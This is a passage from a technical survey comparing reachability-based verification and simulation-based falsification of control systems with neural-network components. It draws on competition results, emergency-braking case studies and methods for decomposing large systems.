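| TORA, reach goal, tanh | proved | 2.4 s | proved | 5.9 s |
| TORA, reach goal, sigmoid | proved | 4.7 s | proved | 7.1 s |
| Unicycle | proved | 8.0 s | proved | 10.5 s |
| Single pendulum | proved | 4.1 s | proved | 0.65 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 5.6 s | proved | 67.3 s |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | violated | 5.6 s | violated | 1.2 s |
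| Airplane | violated | 6.8 s | violated | 6.1 s |
| VerticalCAS, middle, −19.5 | proved | 0.22 s | proved | 0.28 s |
| VerticalCAS, middle, −22.5 | proved | 0.13 s | proved | 0.39 s |
| VerticalCAS, middle, −25.5 | violated | 0.07 s | violated | 0.03 s |
| VerticalCAS, middle, −28.5 | violated | 0.06 s | violated | 0.03 s |
| VerticalCAS, worst, −19.5 | proved | 0.12 s | proved | 0.27 s |
| VerticalCAS, worst, −22.5 | violated | 0.06 s | violated | 0.20 s |
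| VerticalCAS, worst, −25.5 | violated | 0.04 s | violated | 0.03 s |
| VerticalCAS, worst, −28.5 | violated | 0.03 s | violated | 0.04 s |
| Attitude control | proved | 5.2 s | proved | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | proved | 33.4 s | proved | 3,465.8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | 95.0 s | no entry | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved | 411.6 s | proved | 134.9 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved | 2.3 s | proved | 22.5 s |
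| CartPole | proved for a smaller initial set | 227.2 s | unknown | 6.5 s |

CORA and CROWN-Reach returned the same verdict wherever both returned one. CROWN-Reach's results table lists its last entry as "Balancing", presumably CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

Splitting the initial set into boxes explains the largest differences in time. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor and took 58 minutes. For the double pendulum with the less robust controller, it used 225 boxes and proved the case, which CORA did not. JuliaReach also proved it, in 14 minutes with 72 boxes. On the quadrotor, JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank the initial range of each of the six uncertain variables to a hundredth of its original width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

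CORA encloses each violating simulation in a reachable set to rule out numerical error, so the violations are real trajectories. Both tools found that the double pendulum's "more robust" controller violates its requirement. That requirement is tighter than the one for the less robust controller, so the result cannot be used to rank the two controllers.

The VerticalCAS proofs cover less than the benchmark requires. The pilot may choose among several accelerations after most advisories, and the requirement has to hold for every choice. CORA and CROWN-Reach instead used one rule for the whole run, always choosing either the middle acceleration or the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest together. An initial speed of −19.5 passed under both rules, but this does not cover a pilot who mixes them. For the other three speeds, the violations under the "worst" rule are enough to show that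 the requirement fails.

No tool solved the spacecraft docking or CartPole benchmarks as stated. CORA proved CartPole only after the range of each of the four variables was reduced to 40% of its original size, which left about 2.6% of the volume. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a tool has to enclose the network 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the frequent control steps make the enclosures too loose.

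The way a tool models the loop can also change the verification result. immrax cannot hold a control value constant between readings, so it treats the network as acting continuously. Under this assumption, the single pendulum violates its requirement because a trajectory from a corner of the initial set does not reach the safe range within half a second. The other three tools proved the requirement for a different system, in which the network acts every 0.05 seconds, so both results can be correct.

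From 2025 to 2026, the tools improved mostly in speed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware as in 2026, and the four tools that took part in both years solved essentially the same cases. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. A fifth tool, NNV, took part in 2025 but not in 2026.

### Why docking remains unsolved

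In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another and must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

The equations of motion are linear, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons. The spacecraft starts between 70 and 106 units from its target in each of two directions, with a velocity between −0.28 and 0.28 in each. The requirement covers 40 seconds, with one control step per second.

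CORA's simulations look stable, but its enclosure "explodes over time" and proves nothing. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear speed limit. That can only be part of the explanation, because the enclosure grows before anyone compares it with the limit. A very slight overestimate is also enough to cause a false alarm, because at the closest starting point the limit is 0.403 and the highest starting speed is 0.396.

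JuliaReach also failed on the full problem, but succeeded when its developers halved the range of initial velocities. The highest starting speed was then 0.198, less than half the limit.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers for the same robot. The robot starts near the point (3, 3), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each coordinate, and has to be in a square around the origin after six seconds. A square obstacle blocks the direct route. Each controller is a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and acts every 0.2 seconds.

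The first network learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. For the second, the training procedure replaced each state with a set of possible states and used the whole set for the update. CORA had to split the set of states repeatedly to verify the first controller, which took 412 seconds. It verified the second in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach used 640 boxes for the first and 25 for the second, and was six times as fast on the second. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the second.

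This is probably because a network trained on sets reacts less sharply to small changes in the state. Its outputs then vary less over a box, so linear bounds fit them more closely and each step adds less error to the loop. The effect went in the same direction for all four tools, but they all analysed the same pair of networks. Sasaki and colleagues also do not report whether the second controller is slower or otherwise worse at its task.

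### How small the verified systems are

The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. They take at most 12 inputs and send at most six outputs to the plant. The next table shows the sizes for eight benchmarks. It gives the hidden layers as the number of layers times the neurons in each, and the widths are for each variable's initial range.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Initial set | Control steps |
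|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 20 and 1 wide in the cars' positions, 0.2 in their speeds | 50 |
| TORA, reach goal | 4 | 3 × 20 | 0.02 to 0.03 wide | 10 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 0.05 wide in position, 0.01 in angle and speed | 50 |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 5 × 20 in each of nine networks | 4 feet of altitude, one vertical speed | 10 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 0.01 wide | 30 |
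| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 0.8 wide in six variables, exact in the rest | 50 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 36 wide in position, 0.56 in velocity | 40 |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 0.2 wide in position, exact in heading and speed | 30 |

The unicycle proof covers starting positions in a square with sides of 0.05, more than 10 units from the goal. Covering a square with sides of 1 would require 400 such proofs, even with the same narrow ranges for angle and speed.

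### Larger networks and controllers that read images

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) try to make larger problems tractable by treating the plant like part of the network. Their tool, CLIPPER, encloses each non-linear term in the plant's equations between linear functions and passes bounds through the plant and all copies of the network together. If the resulting bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron's range or the set of states at any time step. For the same number of splits, splitting states at later steps gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than splitting only the initial set.

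CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 problems taken from the competition, two more than CORA, and failed on the quadrotor and docking problems. However, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the differential equations with discrete steps and adapted some of the other tools to match, so these results are not comparable with the competition's. For example, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the requirements for the single pendulum and both TORA goal problems in continuous time, but sampled trajectories of the discretised versions violate them.

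Controllers that read camera images pose a further problem because no equation describes what a camera will show in a given state. Researchers therefore add to the loop a second network that generates an image from the state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a generator that produces exactly one image per state, which makes verification easier but leaves out variation in lighting and weather. The paper tests this approach on four tasks, including braking in a driving simulator. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead treats errors in perception as uncertainty about the state, and applies this method to a taxiing aircraft and a rover.

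The largest result so far is for emergency braking. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) considered a car up to 60 metres from an obstacle and travelling at up to 30 metres per second. The controller estimates the distance from 32 × 32 pixel images and sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided the initial states into 10,000 cells and classified each as verified or as having a crash.

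| Images | Verified | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

More than half of the verified grayscale cells needed backward analysis, which starts from the crash states and encloses all states that can lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) developed this combination of forward and backward analysis for controllers that read the state directly. All but three of the unresolved colour cells had not yet been analysed.

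These proofs apply to the generated images, and nothing guarantees that a real camera would produce similar ones. The complete grayscale result uses an older image generator that reproduces the scene poorly. Its images scored 0.449 when compared with images from the driving simulator, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. A new generator with fewer than a tenth as many parameters scored 0.713, and the generator for colour images scored 0.823.

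For the colour images, Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the part of the controller that estimates the distance. The original uses attention, a mechanism that weighs parts of an image against one another and is hard to bound tightly. With about 10 GPU-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells using the replacement and only 10 using an attention network of the original size. The replacement was less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 metres compared with 0.17 for that attention network.

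## Testing systems with learned components by simulation

A simulation-based tool could have kept the original distance estimator, because it only has to run the network, without bounding its outputs. At each control step, the simulator passes the current state or image to the network and uses the value it returns. The network can have any number of neurons, any activation functions, and a memory of earlier inputs. Its size affects only how long each simulation takes. Breach can then calculate the trajectory's robustness, which is the margin by which it satisfies the specification, and search for a violation as before.

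### What is lost without derivatives

The main feature Breach loses on these systems is its estimate of the reachable set. Breach needs the derivatives of the system's equations to compute the sensitivity matrix, and a compiled controller or a program that renders camera images usually doesn't provide them. Repeating the simulation with each uncertain quantity slightly changed in turn gives an approximation of the matrix, but this takes one extra simulation per quantity.

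If the network outputs a label, such as "car" or "no car", even exact derivatives are of little use. A tiny change in the image almost never changes the label, so the calculated sensitivity is zero. Extrapolating from one trajectory therefore can't show where the label flips and the car fails to brake.

Without derivatives, the search for violations also lacks information about which way to change the inputs. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, measured how much this can matter. They tested a steam condenser controlled by a small recurrent network, which has a memory. The steam flow can vary between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35.

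Their method does not need the equations, but it does need a linear approximation of the whole loop at points along each trajectory, which Simulink can supply. Let this be dx/dt = A(t)x + B(t)w, where w is the steam flow. The method finds the critical time t*, which determines the robustness, and the nearest violating point z*. It then solves

dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀλ, with λ(t*) = x(t*) − z*,

backwards in time and changes the steam flow at each moment t by a small step in the direction −B(t)ᵀλ(t). One backward pass gives the change for the whole input signal.

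Random search and simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method, each found no violation in 50 runs of about 600 simulations. When Yaghoubi and Fainekos added the gradient steps, both methods found a violation in all 50 runs, after an average of 87 and 62 simulations respectively. The gradient steps alone, starting from a constant flow of 4, cut the robustness from 0.206 to 0.0003 but never reached a violation. The violations were slight, with an average robustness of about −0.002. The method requires smooth activation functions, so it does not currently cover ReLU networks.

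### Emergency braking with an image classifier

Networks that take images as input are hard to test because there are so many possible images. A colour picture of 1000 × 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, and most combinations of those numbers look like noise. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) therefore searched the driving situations and the pictures separately.

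The main example is a Simulink model of a car approaching a stationary one. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the braking system relies on a camera and an image classifier, and goes into warning mode if the classifier detects a car. It can later switch to braking or to collision mitigation, depending on speed and distance. The initial speed is between 0 and 40 miles per hour and the initial distance between 0 and 60 metres. The system must always keep the distance above zero.

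They first replaced the classifier with one that is always right. This version needs no pictures, so only the initial speed and distance vary. Breach simulated it and divided the combinations of speed and distance into safe and unsafe ones. Better perception cannot prevent the crashes in the unsafe combinations, since they happen even with a perfect classifier.

They then did the same with a classifier that is always wrong. Let U⁺ be the set of combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier and U⁻ the set that are safe with the always-wrong one. The region of uncertainty is

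U⁺ \ U⁻,

the combinations that belong to U⁺ but not to U⁻. Here the classifier's answers can decide whether the car crashes. Since the system uses the classifier only beyond 30 metres, they could restrict this analysis to initial distances of at least 30 metres.

This region is an estimate because Breach obtained both sets from simulations. It also omits any combination that is safe with either extreme classifier but unsafe with one that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A set-based tool such as Flow* could cover these cases by following both possible classifier outputs at every step, if it had the equations of the braking system.

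Dreossi and colleagues next looked for pictures that the classifier gets wrong. They started from a picture of a car on a desert road and varied the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They generated 1,000 pictures, spread evenly over the range of combinations, and ran two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on them. They then interpolated between the results to make a simple map of where each network fails. On 300 further pictures, the map's predictions differed from the network's actual results in 8.7% of cases for AlexNet and 17.3% for Inception-v3. AlexNet made more mistakes overall and tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

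Finally, they ran the full model, with AlexNet, from points in the region of uncertainty where the map predicted a mistake.

| Initial speed (mph) | Initial distance (m) | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Crash |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Crash |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | Safe |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | Safe |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | Safe |

The robustness is the smallest distance in metres, so −24.60 means the simulated car ran 24.6 metres past the point of impact. At 25 miles per hour, the car crashes from 40 metres away but not from 45, and the paper does not explain why.

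To check that perception caused the crashes, they moved the car sideways in the picture to a position where the map predicted a correct answer. At 27 miles per hour and 45 metres, robustness rose from −23.86 to 9.09. At 31 miles per hour and 56 metres, it rose from −24.38 to 12.41.

Testing the network alone would not have shown which mistakes affect safety. For example, Inception-v3 missed a car in one picture but classified the neighbouring pictures correctly. The car was 4.88 metres away, where the braking system uses radar, so the mistake had no effect on safety.

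In a second example, a car in a driving simulator had to brake for cows. Its network had reached 95% accuracy on the validation images. This time Dreossi and colleagues tested the network directly, without the two extreme classifiers. They varied the cow's position, its rotation and the amount of red in the image, and found a cluster of misclassified images. Most of these led to a collision in the simulator, though the paper gives no count.

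### VerifAI and its successors

VerifAI, a Python toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, generalised the search over meaningful features (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). It treats the simulator as a black box and accepts any executable code as the controller or perception system. Users define the features to vary, such as the positions and colours of cars, either directly or in Scenic, a language for describing scenes and the probabilities of their details. VerifAI samples these features, sends each scene to the simulator and scores the resulting trajectory. It stores violations in an "error table", with one row per violation and one column per feature, which engineers can use to find common causes or choose new training images.

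In one test, a self-driving car had to steer around a broken-down car and some traffic cones. VerifAI found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed. In another test, VerifAI varied the starting position of a cart that balances a pole, as well as the pole's mass and length. The neural-network controller failed in 38 of 1,000 simulations.

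More recently, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, applied this approach to larger sets of scenes and rules. They wrote 19 driving rules with an order of priority and tested two agents, a conventional controller and one trained by reinforcement learning, on 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accident scenarios based on collision reports. In common scenarios without pedestrians, the learned agent broke at least one rule in 96.9% of simulations and the conventional one in 76.6%. In near-accident scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, both broke a rule in more than 96% of simulations, but the learned agent's average severity score was about half as high (0.25 compared with 0.47).

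Any single rule violation counts as a failure, and the rules cover comfort and staying near the centre of the lane as well as collisions. These rates therefore do not measure how often the agents would cause an accident.

### The magnet and the steam condenser

The 2026 falsification competition included two systems with neural-network controllers. In the first, the network keeps a levitating magnet at a reference position that changes over time. Let e be the magnet's distance from the reference position r, which lies between 1 and 3. The requirement is

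□[1,37] (e > 0.005 + βr → ◇[0,2] □[0,1] (e < 0.005 + βr)).

Whenever the magnet is outside the tolerance, it must return within two seconds and then stay inside for one second. β is 0.03 in the standard version and 0.04 in the harder one. The larger β widens the tolerance from 0.065 to 0.085 for a reference position of 2, so fewer inputs violate the requirement.

The table uses figures from Khandait and colleagues. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten, followed in brackets by the mean number of simulations in those trials. With free inputs, entrants could choose the form of the signal, provided that jumps in the reference position were at least three seconds apart. With prescribed inputs, the reference position had exactly three constant segments.

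| Method | β = 0.03, free | β = 0.04, free | β = 0.03, prescribed | β = 0.04, prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 (38.6) | 0 | 10 (277.2) | 4 (357.8) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 0 | 10 (129.2) | 1 (305.0) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | no result | 10 (52.9) | no result |
| ConBO-LS | 10 (366.9) | 0 | 10 (75.9) | 0 |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 9 (326.1) | 10 (126.6) | 5 (808.8) |
| GLLMPro | no result | no result | 10 (158.2) | 10 (170.1) |

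With free inputs, random testing always found a violation of the standard version, after 38.6 simulations on average, which suggests that about one random input in 39 violates it. It found no violation of the harder version in 15,000 simulations, which implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one input in 5,000 violates it. Widening the tolerance by less than a third therefore made violations more than a hundred times rarer.

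ForeSee, the Breach-based tool that handles the parts of a formula separately, was the only tool to find a violation of the harder version with free inputs. With prescribed inputs, it succeeded in five trials and random testing in four, so its earlier success may be largely due to the form of input its developers chose. GLLMPro, which gets its inputs from a language model, succeeded in all ten trials and needed hardly more simulations than on the standard version. The organisers' checking program did not confirm the violations reported by ARIsTEO and ATheNA for the magnet.

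The second system was the steam condenser, with the same pressure requirement and range of steam flow that Yaghoubi and Fainekos had used. None of the tools with results for it found a violation. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's gradient method did not take part, and the competing tools could use only simulation results. The contrast suggests that access to linear approximations can matter more than the choice of search method, at least when violations are this small and rare.

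### Does such testing prove anything?

Such testing does not establish safety when it finds no violation, as both the magnet and the condenser show. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia concede that for models like theirs "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that the term "semi-formal verification" is sometimes used for methods that check a formal requirement by best-effort search.

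Testing can still show that a model fails, by finding a violating trajectory. For the braking system, simulation found crashes with a network that processes ordinary photographs, whereas the largest image-based proof in the previous section used pictures of only 32 × 32 pixels. When enclosing tools cannot handle a system, the practical alternative to finding a failure in simulation is usually finding it on the road.

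A failure found in simulation is evidence of a failure in the real system only if the simulator is accurate enough. The braking experiment used artificially composed pictures, so the same mistakes might not occur with a real camera. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) provides some evidence that simulated failures carry over. It used rendered scenes to test models that interpret images of a car's interior. The search found more failures than random testing did, and the failures largely recurred in physical settings.

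Random tests can also bound the probability of a violation. If n independent random simulations all pass, that probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The bound holds only for the distribution from which the inputs were drawn, and it does not apply to a guided search because the inputs are not independent.

Part-X, an algorithm in the 2026 competition, tries to get such bounds from a guided search by dividing the input space and fitting a statistical model to each part. For the condenser with prescribed inputs, its 95% upper bound on the share of violating inputs was 0.0027%. These bounds need careful interpretation, however. On the requirement that a car stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero with prescribed inputs, even though it had found violations in all ten trials.

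Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) combine random testing with proofs in *ScenicProver*. Their emergency-braking system takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera with a learned component. If two readings are within a given error of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the third reading is. The proof therefore needs no information about the learned component when the radar and laser both work within their specifications, which happened in 35% of the scenes. The researchers ran all their simulations on the other 65%.

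After eight hours, the combined method gave a guarantee that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system at the same confidence level. Its bound after 15 minutes was already better than the one from whole-system testing after eight hours. But the guarantee relies on assumptions about the radar, the laser and the brakes, and the experiment replaced the camera and its network with the true distance plus random noise.

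Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, tested a real neural driving policy, though only in simulation. They extended VerifAI to simulate short stretches of road separately, such as a straight, a bend, an intersection and a roundabout. Their method estimates how the policy would perform on routes made up of these pieces, giving more weight to simulations that start in states where the previous piece is likely to end.

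For 27 of 28 combinations of route and requirement, the estimated probability was within about 0.08 of the result from simulating whole routes. The exception was off by 0.12 because the end states of one piece of the route did not match the starting states of the next closely enough. In 15 minutes, the method produced 14.6 times as many simulations as whole-route testing, since the pieces are short and can be simulated in parallel. With the same total computing time, the two methods were almost equally accurate. The practical advantage is that engineers can reuse the same simulations for new routes.

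## Scale, access to the model and present use of the two approaches

Testing by simulation requires only a program that runs, whereas Flow* requires the system's equations. For many engineers, this difference determines which tool they use. If the equations are available, the number of variables, the size of the initial set and the kind of uncertainty determine whether it is practical to compute an enclosure of the reachable states.

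### Access to the model

A Flow* user has to write out the differential equation of every mode, along with each guard, invariant and reset. Breach needs only trajectories, which according to Verimag can come from Simulink, another simulator or recorded data.

Equations can be very useful when they are available. Geretti and colleagues, in their report on the 2026 competition for tools that handle non-linear systems, describe a chemical reaction with three concentrations:

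dx/dt = −αx + βyz

dy/dt = αx − βyz − γy²

dz/dt = γy²

The right-hand sides add up to zero, so x + y + z never changes. Simulation cannot prove this, but KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, proved it for all values of the constants in 0.2 seconds. The numerical tools took between 25 seconds and almost two hours to confine the sum to an interval less than 0.00001 wide, and each run covered only one set of constants.

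A tool must also support the form of the equations. One benchmark in the competition is a car that follows a planned path despite disturbances and measurement errors. PRoTECT, a tool for polynomial systems, could not express the cosine in the car's equations. Ariadne could not combine the disturbances with control values that change in steps. Another benchmark is a power grid with 15 differential equations and 27 algebraic equations. JuliaReach has no method for systems that combine the two, and only CORA completed the analysis.

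### State variables and uncertain quantities

Adding state variables increases computation far more in Flow* than in Breach. At order 4, each of Flow*'s polynomials can have up to 715 terms with nine variables and 46,376 with 30. For the same increase in variables, Breach's simulator only has to integrate 30 equations instead of nine.

The falsification competition includes an F-16 aircraft model with 16 continuous variables, in which the autopilot must avoid hitting the ground for 15 seconds. Only three starting angles are uncertain. Khandait and colleagues report results for five methods on this model. Four found a crash in every trial, after 46 to 389 simulations on average, and the fifth, Part-X, found none. How well Breach scales depends mainly on the number of uncertain quantities, because a search has to vary each of them and the computation needed to map the safe region grows exponentially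 with their number.

Enclosing tools can handle much larger systems if the equations are linear. Althoff (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Linear Dynamics*, describes a benchmark that uses 200 to 2,000 variables to model a beam clamped at one end.

### Splitting a large system into small ones

In 2016, two of Flow*'s developers wrote that many methods for non-linear systems could not get beyond about five to eight variables. Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2016), in *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*, tried to pass this limit by cutting a system into groups of variables and enclosing each group separately. One of their examples consists of two coupled oscillators:

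dx₁/dt = y₁, dy₁/dt = y₁ − y₁x₁² − 2x₁ + x₂

dx₂/dt = y₂, dy₂/dt = y₂ − y₂x₂² − 2x₂ + x₁

The oscillators affect each other only through the last term of each line. The method replaces x₂ in the first line with an unknown input u₂, and x₁ in the second line with u₁. This leaves two independent systems with two variables each. For every time step, the method then does the following:

1. Guess an interval for each input, slightly wider than the current range of the variable it replaces.
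2. Compute a flowpipe for each group, allowing the inputs to vary freely within their intervals.
3. Check that x₁ and x₂ stay within the intervals guessed for u₁ and u₂. If they do, the flowpipes contain the true motion, because the true x₂ is one of the possible inputs u₂. If not, widen the guess or shorten the step.
4. Replace the guesses with the ranges just computed, which are narrower, and repeat until the flowpipes hardly shrink any more.

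For larger systems, an optimisation program chooses the groups so as to cut the fewest links. Each cut loosens the enclosure, because the input that replaces the link varies freely and so allows combinations of x₁ and x₂ that never occur together.

Uncertain inputs were a serious problem for Flow* even without decomposition. Chen and Sankaranarayanan tested it on a two-variable enzyme model whose coefficients could vary over time by up to 0.0002. The remainder intervals grew so fast that Flow* stopped at time 4.44. With steps a tenth as long and a higher order, it ran for 182 seconds and reached only 4.51.

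The improved version stores the remainder of each step and the matrices that describe how later steps stretch and turn it, rather than enclosing the accumulated error in a new box after every step. It multiplies the matrices together before applying them to the remainder, which avoids most of the wrapping effect. This version reached time 10 in 18 seconds.

The table shows results for some of the 14 test problems, in which each tool had to prove that all trajectories ended inside a target set.

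| Model | Variables | Width of initial ranges | Flow* | With decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laub–Loomis enzyme model | 7 | 0.02 | 32 s | 18 s |
| Laub–Loomis enzyme model | 7 | 0.2 | 557 s | 87 s |
| Genetic model | 9 | 0.04 | 560 s | 133 s |
| Three coupled oscillators | 15 | 0.002 | 295 s | 117 s |
| Eight coupled cells | 17 | 0.02 for most variables | over 1 hour | 389 s |
| 14 coupled cells | 29 | 0.02 for most variables | over 1 hour | 1,775 s |
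| Six coupled oscillators | 30 | 0.002 | failed | 515 s |

Decomposition solved all 14 problems and the original Flow* solved seven. VNODE-LP solved two, and CAPD, another tool for enclosing solutions, solved one. However, none of the problems involves jumps. The largest systems also consist of repeated small parts, which suits decomposition, and the initial ranges of the 30-variable system are tiny.

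Chen and Sankaranarayanan also used decomposition to predict collisions while a system is running. Their model has three cars in a row and 12 state variables, with uncertain steering, acceleration, drag and sensor readings. Enclosing the next 0.99 seconds of motion took between 0.68 and 0.81 seconds, so the prediction would be ready shortly before that period ended. The original Flow* took 6.2 to 8.2 seconds, too long to warn of a collision in that period.

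### What enclosing tools achieved in 2026

The 2026 competition also used the Laub–Loomis model, with the same initial sets as in 2016 but a time horizon of 20 instead of 10. Each cell gives the running time and the final width of the enclosure for the fourth variable.

| Tool | Initial ranges 0.02 wide | 0.1 wide | 0.2 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 s, 0.004 | 99 s, 0.029 | 299 s, 0.21 |
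| CORA | 9.3 s, 0.004 | 17 s, 0.042 | 248 s, 0.060 |
| DynIbex | 12 s, 0.01 | 29 s, 0.40 | 1,820 s, 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 s, 0.003 | 0.7 s, 0.019 | 0.9 s, 0.031 |

Three of the four tools took much more time on larger initial sets. DynIbex, which combines interval methods with standard integration formulas, had to split the largest set into 64 pieces, and its final enclosure was still more than 60 times as wide as JuliaReach's. JuliaReach solved the larger problems with a lower order and a looser error tolerance, which explains why it took no longer on them than on the smallest.

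JuliaReach took less than a second on the largest set, while Flow* took 557 seconds in 2016 to cover half the time horizon. Different computers and accuracy requirements account for some of this gap. JuliaReach also used polynomials that were only linear in the starting values. With seven variables, such a polynomial needs eight terms, compared with up to 330 at order 4. The non-linear part goes into the remainder. This works well here because the trajectories converge, but the bounds could be too loose for a system whose trajectories spread apart.

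The next table covers the other benchmarks. A dash means that the tool gave no result.

| Benchmark | Variables | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a path | 10 | – | 152 s | 573 s | 32 s |
| Chemical reaction, fastest rates | 3 | 594 s | 310 s | 6,432 s | 217 s |
| Coupled oscillators with an uncertain parameter | 5 | – | 571 s | 1,028 s | 0.4 s |
| Predator–prey model with tangential crossing | 2 | 81 s | 9.6 s | 21 s | 1.6 s |
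| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | – | 37 s | 141 s | 61 s |
| Power grid | 15, plus 27 algebraic | – | 299 s | – | – |

The coupled oscillators show that one uncertain parameter can make analysis much harder. The coupling strength lies between 1 and 3, and the tools treat it as a constant fifth state variable. CORA had to split the initial set into 13 parts and add two artificial guards to keep the enclosure from growing uncontrollably. DynIbex started from only five parts of the initial box, each with one variable at an extreme value, and still needed 363 runs. Geretti and colleagues write that numerical problems kept CORA from finishing, but they also report its running time and settings.

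In the rendezvous benchmark, a spacecraft may abort its approach at any moment between minutes 120 and 150. Ariadne follows the resulting branches separately and cannot merge them, so their number became unmanageable. Flow* merges segments at a jump to avoid this problem.

An enclosure of the reachable set covers time only up to a horizon, but other kinds of proof can cover unlimited time. PRoTECT searches for a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is at most zero on the initial set, positive on the bad set, and never increases along a trajectory. If such a function exists, no trajectory can get from the initial set to the bad set. PRoTECT found one for each version of the Laub–Loomis problem in 4.4 seconds. It does not yet support jumps, and a failed search does not show that the system is unsafe.

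### What a proof leaves open

A sound tool's proof may not hold for the real system if the model differs from it. JuliaReach cannot handle disturbances that vary over time, so its developers treated them as unknown constants in the car benchmark. A mass on a spring shows how much this can matter. It starts from rest at x = 0 and obeys d²x/dt² = −x + w, with w between −0.3 and 0.3. If w is constant, x never exceeds 0.6. If w changes sign each time the mass turns around, so that it always pushes in the direction of motion, the swings grow without limit. JuliaReach's proof for the car therefore does not cover disturbances that change over time.

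The tool's own code may also contain errors. While moving KeYmaera X to a new version of its programming language, its developers introduced a bug that affected the car benchmark. The tool completed the proof, but a final check rejected it because the proved statement did not match the original.

Checking every step of a proof protects strongly against such bugs but requires a lot of computation. KeYmaera X can certify a Taylor model this way. For the Laub–Loomis model, it needed 23 million proof steps to cover the first 0.1 of 20 time units.

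Rounding can also introduce errors. Ariadne controls the rounding of every numerical operation so that its results remain valid enclosures. PRoTECT's certificate for the coupled oscillators holds only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, and its solvers showed some numerical instability. The certificate is strong evidence of safety, but a complete proof would require checking it exactly.

Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged the results of five of the six non-linear tools to be repeatable. KeYmaera X is not on their list. Repeating a run can reveal that a result depends on one person's computer, but a bug in the tool would produce the same wrong answer again.

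### Simulations with a proved margin

Like Breach, some tools simulate trajectories, but they also surround each one with a margin that provably contains the trajectories that start nearby. Girard and Pappas proposed a method of this kind in 2006. The method needs a bound β(d, t), often called a discrepancy function, on the distance at time t between two trajectories that start a distance d apart. This bound must shrink to zero as d does.

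For dx/dt = 1 + x², the gap between two solutions x and x′ grows at a relative rate of x + x′. If both stay below 0.65, this rate is at most 1.3, so the gap grows by a factor of at most e^0.13, or about 1.139, by time 0.1. The trajectory from 0.25 ends at 0.3593, and solutions that start up to 0.25 away must end within 0.285 of it. This gives an enclosure from about 0.074 to 0.645, which is below 0.65, so the assumption holds. Adding a second simulation, from 0.375, lowers the upper end to about 0.637, which is below the bad set x ≥ 0.64. A full proof that the system avoids this set would also have to allow for numerical error in the simulations.

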